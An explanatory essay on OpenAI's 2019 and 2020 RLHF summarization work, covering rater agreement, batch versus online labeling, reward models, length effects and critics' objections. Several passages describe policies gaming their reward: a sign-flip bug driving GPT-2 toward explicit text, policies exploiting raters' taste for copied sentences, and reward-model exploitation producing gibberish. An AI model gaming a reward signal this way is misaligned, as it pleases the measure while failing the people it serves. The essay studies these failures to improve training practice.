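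The policy was meant to maximize r − K, where r is the reward model's score and K is the KL penalty. Someone reorganized the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the whole expression. That change alone would give −r + K, which rewards both bad text and distance from normal language, and usually produces gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the policy maximized −(r + K), or −r − K. It still lost reward for straying from fluent English, but it gained reward for whatever raters liked least. The instructions for the sentiment task told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy learned to write it.

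*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai and Writer, presents a single deleted minus sign as a plausible cause of the failure, since OpenAI never published the exact details. Each time raters rejected explicit text, the reward model would have learned to score it lower, and the reversed sign would have turned that lower score into a larger reward.

Raters had no good way to object. Scale's system returned only the number of the chosen output, so when all four continuations were explicit, a rater could only pick the least bad one. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. Closer contact might also have worked, if raters could have messaged researchers directly and one had been awake to respond.

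### Was online collection necessary?

Despite these problems, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that online collection was necessary for the best results on summarization. The evidence for this is weak.

The clearest evidence for online collection is that raters preferred the online model to the offline one by nearly two to one on both datasets. But these raters worked for the same company and followed the same instructions as those whose labels had trained both models, and the researchers doubted their judgment. Fresh comparisons correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters want, but they can't correct a difference between what raters want and what researchers want, and may even help the policy exploit it. The online model may therefore have won without writing better summaries.

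The result also comes from one training run of each kind. The random choice of 1,024 posts adds an error of only about 1.6 percentage points, but separate training runs can differ by much more. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels lost 60% to 40% to the one with 30,000. The researchers thought noise had probably distorted that result. The same kind of noise could account for much of the online model's 64% win over the offline model.

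The researchers also compared the models' ROUGE scores, which don't depend on raters. Averaged over three versions of the metric, the scores were:

| Model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 15,000 labels | 10.1 | 29.6 |
| Online, 30,000 labels | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Online, 60,000 labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Offline, 60,000 labels | 11.1 | 25.6 |

On Reddit posts, the online and offline models trained on 60,000 labels had almost the same ROUGE scores. On news articles, the online model led by about three points, but the three online models differed from each other by nearly as much, and the one with the fewest labels did best. Ziegler and colleagues say in a footnote that the gap may be "largely noise". ROUGE is also a poor measure of quality. Copying the first three sentences of a news article scored 31.6, higher than any model in the table.

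Better evidence comes from the researchers, who read the offline model's Reddit summaries and found that they were often inaccurate. They didn't report how many were, and the accuracy check on 30 summaries per dataset didn't include the offline model. But online collection did better on both datasets by both measures, though only narrowly on one dataset, as the theory of distribution shift predicts it should. It probably did help the policy learn what raters rewarded.

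Nobody has confirmed the result with the public code, which covers only offline collection. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), the AI company Hugging Face used substitutes for lost or corrupted OpenAI data and closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks. It did not attempt the summaries.

The 2019 experiment also didn't test slower labeling, so it provided no direct evidence that slower labels would have been better. Ziegler and colleagues had expected to need online collection, so they gathered even the offline labels under the fast-turnaround rules. Raters worked under the same time pressure for both models, which made the comparison fairer but removed offline collection's main advantage, time to check the answers.

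Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless concluded that data quality had limited their results, and that online collection had lowered that quality. They planned to collect data in batches next. Jiwei Li and colleagues had come to a similar view about dialogue models in 2016, after a simulation in which batched and online training performed about equally well.

The researchers also wanted less ambiguous questions. Two people may disagree about which of four flawed summaries is best, but if one person describes a flaw, the other can usually agree that it is real. The researchers therefore suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it. They did not list closer contact with the raters among their lessons.

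## What did OpenAI change in 2020?

Stiennon and colleagues changed two things to get better data from raters. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which they called the offline setting. They also kept a "hands-on relationship" with the raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback.

Six of the nine researchers had worked on the 2019 project, and both changes address problems they had reported there. Raters had preferred copied summaries that the researchers considered mediocre, and the researchers had trained the reward model on labels before anyone could check them.

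### Four reward models

The project did not follow a regular cycle of labeling, reward model training and policy training. The researchers chose which models' summaries to show raters based on "what seemed best at the time", without a systematic plan. They also improved their data cleaning and training settings during the project. They think a simpler, more orderly process would probably have given the same results.

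OpenAI trained four generations of reward model, each on all the comparisons collected by then. The notes Stiennon and colleagues released with the data place the training comparisons in batches 3 to 10, so each generation added about two batches. The table totals the counts in the paper's appendix and groups each generation's new comparisons by the more heavily optimized summary in each pair.

| Reward model | New comparisons | Total so far | With a summary from a reinforcement-learned policy | With a best-of-N summary, but none from a reinforcement-learned policy | With only human-written or supervised summaries |
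|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 | 0 | 10,790 |
| Second | 31,124 | 41,914 | 0 | 4,192 | 26,932 |
| Third | 5,231 | 47,145 | 2,599 | 2,194 | 438 |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 64,709 | 12,081 | 2,993 | 2,490 |

Best-of-N is a cheap way to get summaries that a reward model scores highly without training a new policy. The researchers sampled N summaries of a post from a supervised model, scored them all, and kept the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence between this procedure and the supervised model is

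KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.2 for the best of 8 summaries and 5.2 for the best of 512. Reinforcement learning moved some policies much further, up to 19. When the two methods reached the same average score, raters found their summaries about equally good, although the reinforcement-learned policy had moved further from the supervised model to get there.

Best-of-N needs no training, so soon after a new reward model was ready, raters could judge the summaries it scored highest. The second generation's data included best-of-8 summaries selected using the first reward model. The third generation's data was the first to include summaries from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

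### How fresh were the comparisons?

Of the 64,709 comparisons behind the final reward models, 14,680 (23%) include a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. None of the first 41,914 comparisons include one, but half of the third generation's new comparisons do, as do 69% of the fourth's. The public training split is larger, at 92,858 rows, but the share is similar, at about 21% according to counts that Hugging Face published in 2024 when it reproduced the 2020 project.

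The next table lists the policies trained with reinforcement learning whose outputs raters saw. β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the last two columns show the number of training comparisons.

| Policy | Trained against | β | KL from supervised baseline | Compared with another source | Compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | First reward model | 0.35 | 1.8 | 2,599 | 0 |
| 1.3B | Third reward model | 0.10 | 3.8 | 2,128 | 372 |
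| 1.3B | Third reward model | 0.07 | 9.4 | 648 | 4,256 |
| 1.3B | Third reward model | 0.05 | 19.0 | 640 | 4,037 |
| 1.3B (final) | Fourth reward model | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.7B (final) | Fourth reward model | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |

The training data include no comparisons of the final policies' outputs because the researchers trained those policies after the last labels had come in. The data were therefore partly on-policy, since raters had judged outputs from recent policies one generation older than the final ones.

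This gap was probably harmless for the smaller final policy. That policy ended up at a distance of 18 from its baseline, and raters had already judged thousands of summaries from a policy at a distance of 19. The two policies had the same size, starting point and penalty, so they probably moved in similar directions, though similar distances alone don't guarantee this.

The larger final policy differed more from the training data, where every summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had trained a 6.7-billion-parameter policy against the third-generation reward model, but in Hugging Face's counts that policy's summaries appear only in the validation data.

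The pairing also made it harder to detect a fault shared by all of a policy's summaries. For the two policies that had moved furthest, 87% of the comparisons were between two summaries by the same policy. Only the other 1,288, which compared those policies' summaries with another source's, could reveal such a fault. They may have been enough to reveal an obvious one, but they were a small part of the 64,709 comparisons.

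### What slower batches made possible

In 2020, training started only when the researchers decided that a batch was ready, so they had time to check the labels first.

Researchers need many answers from a rater to recognize carelessness. Suppose that a careful rater agrees with colleagues on 75% of shared questions and a careless one on 60%, and that 15% of everyone's questions are shared. After 100 comparisons, each rater has answered only 15 shared questions, and the random error in the agreement rate is about 12 percentage points, too large to tell the two apart. After 1,000 comparisons, with 150 shared questions, the error is about 4 points and the difference is fairly clear. In an online system, the reward model would already have trained on many of those 1,000 labels. With batches, researchers can find the problem before training on the labels, then talk to the rater, collect the labels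 again or drop them.

Researchers can also look for patterns across raters, such as a type of post they disagree about. According to a summary drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter* and posted in an online discussion of OpenAI's paper, this kind of convenience is the main benefit of batches, since researchers can analyze each batch as a unit.

However, when Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering out labels, the reward model generally became less accurate. Labels that raters were unsure about were less useful for training than confident ones but still worth including, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. The extra time was therefore probably more useful for correcting raters than for filtering their labels.

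The researchers did not run an online version for comparison. A NeurIPS reviewer of OpenAI's paper asked whether anyone had tested the claim that offline feedback was better.

### How OpenAI trained its raters

The researchers wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and the whole rater procedure follows from this aim. They hired raters because they could not make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for the smaller model states that they "explicitly defined" a good summary, passed the definition on to raters through instructions, and gave feedback at several stages.

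The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same task, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions told raters to consider, roughly from most to least important:

- **Essence:** whether the summary represents the post well
- **Clarity:** whether it is easy to read and understand
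- **Accuracy:** whether its information matches the post
- **Purpose:** whether it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice
- **Concision:** whether it is short and to the point
- **Style:** whether it is written in the style of the post

The published part of OpenAI's instructions does not mention copying, and neither did the 2019 instructions. But the order of the list discourages copying. A copied sentence does well on accuracy and style, but one or two sentences from a rambling Reddit post rarely convey its essence.

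Some summaries are hard to compare even with the list, and the researchers picked one example to show this. A poster is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. The researchers considered this inaccurate because she never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other summary says only that she thinks she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers told raters that there were no strict rules for such trade-offs and that they would learn to make them through practice and feedback.

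Raters got that practice in a paid training stage, in which they all compared the same set of summaries. After some comparisons, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

At the start of each real comparison, before seeing the post, the rater read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposes ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would not notice. It also hinders the shortcut that the researchers suspected in 2019, because raters can't recognize copied sentences without seeing the original.

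One comparison in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released is an example of this step. The poster had a car accident in the Netherlands and wants the other driver's speed investigated. A policy trained with reinforcement learning wrote that the accident "caused me 2-3m damage", mistaking the distance the car slid for damage, and did not make clear who had been speeding. In a note on this summary, the rater asked whether fast driving caused the accident. On the human-written summary, the rater wrote "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the rater chose the human-written summary.

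Raters answered on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred, but the researchers used the confidence levels when choosing among trained reward models. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which the rater's choices would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time, and they tested the models only on answers above that level.

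Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the answers as a rough measure of quality and showed raters the cases where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also occasionally redid the task themselves to measure how closely each rater's choices matched theirs. They kept good raters for the whole project and fired the worst performers.

### Talking to raters

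The roughly 80 contractors on OpenAI's project came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Lionbridge and Scale. Scale had also supplied the raters in 2019. The main difference was that the researchers now talked to the raters directly. They answered questions in the chat room, held office hours, and had occasional video calls about points of disagreement. Raters also discussed difficult comparisons with each other in the chat room.

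The researchers built their own website for the rating work. Each rater had a profile, so the researchers could assign different comparisons to different raters. The site also let raters explain a choice or raise a concern about a question, which they had no good way to do during the 2019 bug.

OpenAI paid raters by the hour, not by the number of comparisons they finished. This weakened the incentive to rush but did not remove it, because raters had to reach a minimum speed to pass the training. The work was slow. Stiennon and colleagues reported that the training data took thousands of rater hours, plus a lot of researcher time. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison.

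Some of the raters' questions changed the written guidance. Besides comparing summaries, raters scored some of them from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. For this task, the researchers first scored some summaries themselves to find the confusing points. They then wrote instructions, had a few raters try them out, and answered those raters' common questions in an FAQ for the larger group. One question was apparently about the accuracy scale. A summary with any statement not in the post, however small, could score at most 5, and one with no errors or misleading implications scored 7, so it was unclear when to give a 6. The instructions referred confused raters to the FAQ.

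The researchers also changed the guidance when raters moved from Reddit posts to news articles. They told raters to put less weight on whether the sentences flowed, because the human-written news summaries had started out as bullet points.

The researchers report that their procedures became more rigorous over the course of the project, but how quickly they revised their guidelines is unknown. They don't say when they made the revisions, how many versions they wrote, or how long it typically took for a rater's question to lead to a change in the instructions. They could have answered questions quickly in the chat room, but only people who read the chat would have seen the answers. The FAQ is the clearest documented case of raters' questions leading to new written guidance, and it was for the 1-to-7 scores, which the researchers did not use to train the reward model.

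A revision also couldn't change the labels that raters had already given. Each reward model trained on every earlier batch, so if the researchers clarified their standard halfway through, later models still learned from a mixture of old and new judgments. The researchers watched for gradual changes in raters' standards and found none beyond the noise.

None of these practices was new. A commenter in the online discussion of OpenAI's paper wrote that anyone with experience of data labeling already knew the value of clear guidelines and close relationships with raters. The commenter thought other researchers used anonymous crowdworkers because they lacked the time and money for anything better. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers thought that a close relationship with raters "cannot be a good contribution", but later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6, having "completely underestimated"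 the work.

### The summaries got better

The main test compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's about 70% of the time. A supervised model about ten times as large as the smaller policy, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, won 43% of the time.

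Part of this advantage came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices, using only which models had written the two summaries and how long the summaries were. It can be written as

log-odds that raters prefer A to B = q_A − q_B + c × log(length of A / length of B)

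where q is a quality score for each model and c measures how much raters favor length. If the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and what remains is the difference in quality. This adjustment reduced the larger policy's win rate from about 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, its advantage fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of its lead over the human-written summaries. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

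Beating the posters' summaries is a modest achievement, since some posters put little effort into them. The 1-to-7 scores are easier to interpret. Raters gave the larger policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for the supervised model of the same size. The policies did better than the supervised models on every measure, especially coverage of the important points. They still made mistakes, and OpenAI reports that raters gave 7% of the smaller policy's summaries an accuracy score of 4 or less.

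As far as the commenter in the online discussion could tell, the same raters judged the final summaries and made the choices that trained the reward model. That would favor the policies over the supervised models, which had never learned from these raters. The 2019 evaluation had the same overlap, and the raters' enthusiasm proved misleading. The 2020 result is more credible because raters now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

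Preference training also no longer pushed the policies strongly towards copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of word pairs in a summary that also appear, in the same order, in the post. The larger policy's share was 46%, slightly below the 49% of the supervised model it started from. The smaller policy's share rose from 49% to 53%. Models with no training on summaries copied more, at 61% to 76%. These figures are not comparable with the 71% reported in 2019, which counted whole copied sentences. The supervised starting point probably helped limit copying, as it had in 2019.

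The larger policy also summarized news articles well, without any training on news summaries. Its summaries scored 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts and 5.54 for the human-written news summaries. The first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, scored highest, at 6.23.

OpenAI reported that the larger policy's news summaries were better than the human-written ones after controlling for length, but this depends on how one adjusts for length. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters and the human-written ones 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 characters would add 0.87 points to the policy's score but only 0.14 to the human writers'. By that estimate, the policy's summaries would score about 6.5 if they were as long as the human-written ones, which is much higher than the human writers'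 score. If the human-written summaries were as short as the policy's, they would score about 5.3, still slightly higher than the policy's. The first calculation assumes that the trend continues to lengths the policy almost never produced, so the safer conclusion is that the two were about equally good for their length.

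## Did those changes cause the better summaries?

Batches and close contact probably helped, but nobody knows how much, because OpenAI never varied either one alone. Raters did begin to agree with the researchers much more often. But OpenAI also switched to larger models and started from versions already trained on human-written summaries, and those two changes might have produced most of the improvement even with the 2019 raters.

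It is also hard to say how big the improvement was. The most obvious measure, how often raters preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones, fell from 96% for the 2019 model to about 70% for the best 2020 policy. The researchers distrusted the 96% because it came from raters who liked copied sentences, but Stiennon and colleagues did not have anyone compare summaries from the two projects side by side. The belief that the 2020 summaries were better rests mainly on the researchers' own reading and on raters they had trained to agree with them.

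### What OpenAI claimed

Stiennon and colleagues credit their procedure with the "high labeler-researcher agreement" they measured. According to OpenAI's post, the 2019 raters often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, which made the trained models worse. In this explanation, batches and contact brought raters' choices closer to the researchers', and those choices then trained better models. OpenAI tested neither step. It had no second group of raters working at a distance and no continuous labeling for comparison, and it did not train a new model on the old labels.

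The post also lists larger models and more feedback data among the advances, and attributes part of the success to scaling up the reward model and policy. More data is the least likely cause of the better summaries. The main 2019 summarization models were each trained on 60,000 labels, and the final 2020 reward models on 64,709. Each 2019 label also picked the best of four summaries, while a 2020 label compared only two.

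It was still reasonable to credit better labels, given what had gone wrong in 2019. The 2019 policy had learned very well what its raters rewarded, but they rewarded copying. More labels of the same kind, or a better training algorithm, would have made the policy even better at pleasing those raters. If their standard was at fault, OpenAI had to change it or change the raters. This reasoning supports close contact with raters more directly than it supports collecting labels in batches, since the extra time batches allow improves labels only if someone uses it to check them or talk to the raters.

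### What else changed

The table leaves out timing and contact.

| | 2019 | 2020 | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion | The larger 2020 policy beat human-written summaries about 70% of the time, the smaller one 61% |
| Starting point of the main policies | GPT-2 | A model trained on human-written summaries | In 2019, this start cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6% |
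| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Filtered Reddit posts only | The human-written summaries that the filter removed were worse, according to the reward model |
| Length of the model's summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | Up to 48 tokens | No direct test |
| Question put to raters | Which of four is best? | Which of two is better, and how confident are you? | No direct test |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate networks earned more reward |
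| Randomness in the tested summaries | Moderate (temperature 0.7 on Reddit posts) | None (temperature 0) | Temperature 0 gave better summaries |

The value network is the part of the reinforcement learning algorithm that predicts how much reward an unfinished summary will receive. When it shares parameters with the policy, training it can damage what the policy learned earlier. Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of giving the value network its own parameters, but they measured the reward model's score, not human opinion.

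The length rules may have mattered more than they appear to. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues penalized the model for any summary that did not end between 55 and 75 tokens, while a Reddit poster's own summary could be a few words long. Two or three copied sentences could therefore beat the poster's summary just by covering more of the post. In 2020, every human-written summary had at least 24 tokens and the model could not write more than 48, so the human and model summaries were much closer in length.

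The choice of texts also made copying much less effective. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts mainly because simple copying already works very well on news articles. The 2020 raters also preferred simple copying on news, so even the new procedure might have produced a model that copied if OpenAI had trained the model on news articles.

### The start that had already stopped the copying

The supervised start is a serious rival explanation because it had worked before. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy first on human-written summaries and then on raters' feedback. It had the same type of raters, the same instructions and the same online collection as the main model, but it rarely copied whole sentences from Reddit posts. Copying, the most visible fault of the 2019 summaries, could therefore disappear without any change in how OpenAI worked with raters.

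OpenAI did not make this policy its main result because the policy often got facts wrong. The researchers found 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 26 of 30 for the copying model. On news articles, the figures were 20 and 29. Raters preferred the copying model 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news articles, a reasonable preference if they cared about accuracy.

A supervised start alone therefore can't explain the 2020 results, because something also had to make the paraphrases accurate. Larger models with better initial training are an obvious candidate. The smaller 2020 policy was only 1.7 times the size of the 2019 one, but its initial training used a broader collection of text, including books, Wikipedia and a large web crawl. If that explanation is right, the supervised start stopped the copying, the more capable model stopped mixing up names and events,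 and the raters mattered little.

This account fits most of what the two papers report about the policies. It doesn't explain why the raters' own choices changed.

### Did raters move closer to the researchers?

Guessing would give 25% agreement on the four-way questions of 2019 but 50% on the two-way questions of 2020. This formula puts the agreement figures on a common scale:

rescaled agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

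Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Agreement between a rater and a researcher scored (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.17, in 2019. In 2020 it scored (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.54.

| Who made the choices | 2019, Reddit posts | Rescaled | 2020, Reddit posts | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A rater and a researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
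| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |
| A rater and a researcher, all training data | No figure | | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two raters, all training data | No figure | | 72% | 0.44 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, while agreement between raters and researchers tripled. In 2019, raters seemed to agree more with each other than with the researchers, which suggested that they shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. In 2020, they agreed more with the researchers than with each other, by more than three standard errors.

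The first three rows for 2020 cover only pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, which the researchers had labeled most often. The estimate for the whole training set, weighted by how much each rater contributed, is 73%, with a standard error of 3 points. This estimate better represents the labels that trained the reward models, and it is still far above the 2019 level after rescaling.

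The formula doesn't fully correct for the change from four options to two. Suppose two of four summaries are good and two are bad, and everyone can tell good from bad but has no preference within each group. If two people each choose the best of the four, they pick at random between the good ones and agree half the time, which rescales to 0.33. If they instead judge random pairs from the same four, they agree about 83% of the time, which rescales to 0.67, twice as high even though their tastes haven't changed.

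Dividing the rater–researcher figure by the researcher–researcher figure from the same year gives a safer comparison, because both figures come from the same type of question. The ratio rises from about 0.36 in 2019 to about 1.2 in 2020, or to about 1.0 using the figure for the whole training set. The number of options is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

The two estimates also differ in other ways. The 2019 estimate uses only 100 questions, all about the original GPT-2's outputs. In 2020, the researchers left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which raises agreement by removing some of the hardest cases. Agreement also varied a lot with the raters' skill and the summaries being compared. It was about 65% for the least skilled raters on two summaries by the same policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 85% for the best raters when one summary was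 human-written and the other came from a supervised model.

### Had the shared standard changed?

Pooling several raters' answers is a better test of what they have in common, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. On the 2020 pairs with the most researcher labels, a single rater matched a researcher 78% of the time, and the combined choice of at least three raters matched a researcher 84% of the time. In part of the training data, using the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Pooling would not have increased agreement like this if the raters had shared a standard very different from the researchers'.

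In 2019, pooling raters' answers gave results the researchers thought were plainly wrong. On 97% of posts, the majority of three raters preferred the first three sentences of the Reddit post to its human-written summary. By contrast, the smaller reward model trained on the 2020 labels gave the human-written summary the higher score 63% of the time, and the larger one did so 56% of the time.

The 2020 filter explains only part of this reversal. Stiennon and colleagues found that the human-written summaries it removed scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which reduces their odds of winning by a factor of about 1.6. The odds of a human-written summary beating the first three sentences rose at least tenfold between the two projects, even after a rough correction for majority voting, which exaggerates lopsided preferences. A reward model only approximates its raters' choices, but the 2020 raters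 also gave low scores to summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts.

These figures are good evidence that the labels changed, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI kept only raters who agreed with the researchers often enough in training, and later fired the worst performers. A team could get high agreement without giving any feedback, by testing many people and keeping those who already shared its taste. We can't tell from the agreement figures how much of the change came from this kind of selection and how much from teaching.

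One result suggests that discussion helps. Researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Many disagreements may therefore come from a detail that one person missed, although people also defer to colleagues in discussions. There is no similar figure for raters, and the agreement data don't show whether batches made any difference.

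### Why didn't removing the worst labels help?

OpenAI's attempts to filter out the worst 2020 labels generally made the reward model less accurate. If better labels had caused the improvement, this filtering should have improved the reward model further.

Part of the reason is that filtering reduces the amount of data. In the 2020 project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so discarding a fifth of them should lower it by about 0.35 points. A filter helps only if the better quality of the remaining labels raises accuracy by more than that. The researchers had also fired the worst raters by then, so there were fewer bad labels to remove.

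The rescaled figures suggest another reason. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two people find it with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their mistakes are independent, their rescaled agreement on two-way questions is

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

For two equally good researchers with a rescaled agreement of 0.46, p is about 0.84. Raters in the 2020 training set agreed with researchers as often as researchers agreed with each other, so their p was also about 0.84, and they were wrong on about 16% of comparisons. Applying the formula to the rescaled 2019 figures gives an error rate of about 38% for the 2019 raters. This estimate is rough because the 2019 questions had four options and the raters' mistakes were probably not independent.

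*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports how much errors like these matter. The researchers deliberately made some of the preference labels wrong in experiments on two tasks. When fewer than 30% were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

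By these estimates, the 2019 labels were close to the range where errors become very harmful, and the 2020 labels were well below it. The drop from 38% to 16% could therefore have helped a great deal, while removing a few more bad labels in 2020 would hardly matter. But if the 2019 raters shared a preference for copied text, an experiment with random errors probably understates the harm, because the reward model can learn a shared preference and the policy can exploit it.

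Careful raters can also disagree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from OpenAI's released data. In one, 22 raters split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip. This was probably because the summaries were similar, not because the raters were careless. Both summaries were about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. In the other example, all 22 raters preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

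Gooding and Mansoor then built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each one. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model. A set with the full range of agreement produced the most accurate one, more accurate even than the model trained on the set with the highest agreement. A reward model learns about obvious faults from easy comparisons, but it needs some close ones to learn finer distinctions.

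The raters' confidence levels show the same pattern. Hugging Face trained a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model on OpenAI's labels and found that it predicted 80% and 77% of choices at the two ends of the nine-point scale, but only 58% to 59% of those next to the middle. This is what one would expect, because a 1 on OpenAI's scale means strong confidence in one summary and a 9 means strong confidence in the other. Hugging Face read a 1 as very low confidence and was surprised by the high accuracy there.

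### How much could model size explain?

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the model size added about 1.8 points of accuracy, and doubling the data added about 1.1. Going from the 2019 size of 774 million parameters to 6.7 billion is about 3.1 doublings, so it should add roughly 5.6 points. OpenAI would have needed about 34 times as many comparisons to get the same gain from data alone.

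Size should add only about 1.3 points for the smaller 2020 model, yet its summaries also did well. Size is therefore a strong explanation for the larger model's lead over the smaller one, but a weak explanation for the smaller model's success. These estimates all assume that the trend also holds for the 2019 models, which had different initial training.

Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2020 project is the best available test of model size, because it kept the labels the same and changed the model. The team trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each, and used GPT-3.5 to compare their summaries with human-written ones. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies moved very far from their baseline and wrote strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5 chose their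 summaries less than 20% of the time.

The reward models differed in the same way. On the same pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing, while the two larger sizes agreed 73% and 77% of the time. Careful labels were therefore not sufficient, since the same labels led to a good policy in one case and gibberish in another.

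Model size was not the only factor either, since OpenAI's own 1.3-billion-parameter policy succeeded with these labels. OpenAI had tried at least seven learning rates for each reward model and kept the best of several runs, while Hugging Face deliberately used one learning rate for everything. The careful tuning may be why OpenAI's small model succeeded.

### What did critics say in 2020?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) critiqued OpenAI's paper in *on learning to summarize*. One objection was that the same raters seemed to have trained the policies and judged them, which in nostalgebraist's view nearly guaranteed that the policies would beat the supervised models.

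The agreement rates are evidence against part of this objection. In the main evaluation, raters agreed with researchers and with each other equally often, 73% of the time. If the policies had mainly learned the raters' own tastes, raters should have agreed with each other more often than with researchers. The larger reward model also matched researchers' choices on supervised summaries 78% of the time, but raters' only 71% of the time. It seems to have learned mostly what the two groups had in common. But the researchers had taught these raters, so neither group was independent, and the objection still applies to the standard they shared.

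The post's other main objection was that the results don't show how much each of two ideas in OpenAI's work contributed: learning a reward model from human choices, and using reinforcement learning to raise its score. Nostalgebraist wanted to know how far ordinary supervised training could get with some extra annotation. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, since they could not afford to have raters spend as much time writing good summaries as they spent comparing them, and then train a supervised model on the written ones. Close contact might have improved written summaries too, in which case less of the gain from OpenAI's method would be due to the comparisons.

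Two people who replied discussed what had changed since 2019. One, evidently the writer Gwern, pointed out that the 2019 project already had a KL penalty, so the cause had to be something else, like more or better labels or bigger models. The other guessed that label quality and the larger model were the main causes.

Gwern had also tried OpenAI's 2019 method on music in a text notation. Gwern rated the samples personally, so the researcher and rater couldn't disagree, but the results were still disappointing. Gwern also let the policy exploit the reward model and then labeled the bad outputs, hoping to correct the reward model, but the policy produced slightly different bad outputs.

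Gwern thought that the reward model was failing to learn subtle preferences from the available ratings, and that larger models solved this by learning more from each example. This is one person's informal experience with a different task, and the public code worked only with a model of 124 million parameters. Still, fresh labels and perfect contact between researcher and rater were not enough in this case.

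### What can the released labels show?

At Google, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, also used OpenAI's labels to train summarizers that the raters never saw, with a simpler method than reinforcement learning. On Reddit posts, these summarizers did significantly better than supervised baselines in both automatic and human evaluation, and their results were competitive with those of the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI had used.

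This work and Hugging Face's show that the benefit of the labels did not depend on OpenAI's models, the details of its reinforcement learning, or raters judging the outputs of the model being trained. Zhao and colleagues' human evaluation makes it less likely that OpenAI's gains just reflected the tastes of about 80 contractors.

But every team that reuses the labels relies on the way OpenAI collected them. A successful reproduction would show that the labels were good enough, but continuous collection or distant raters might have produced labels that were just as good. OpenAI also collected the dataset over repeated rounds, so a new model's success with it doesn't show that one round would have been enough.

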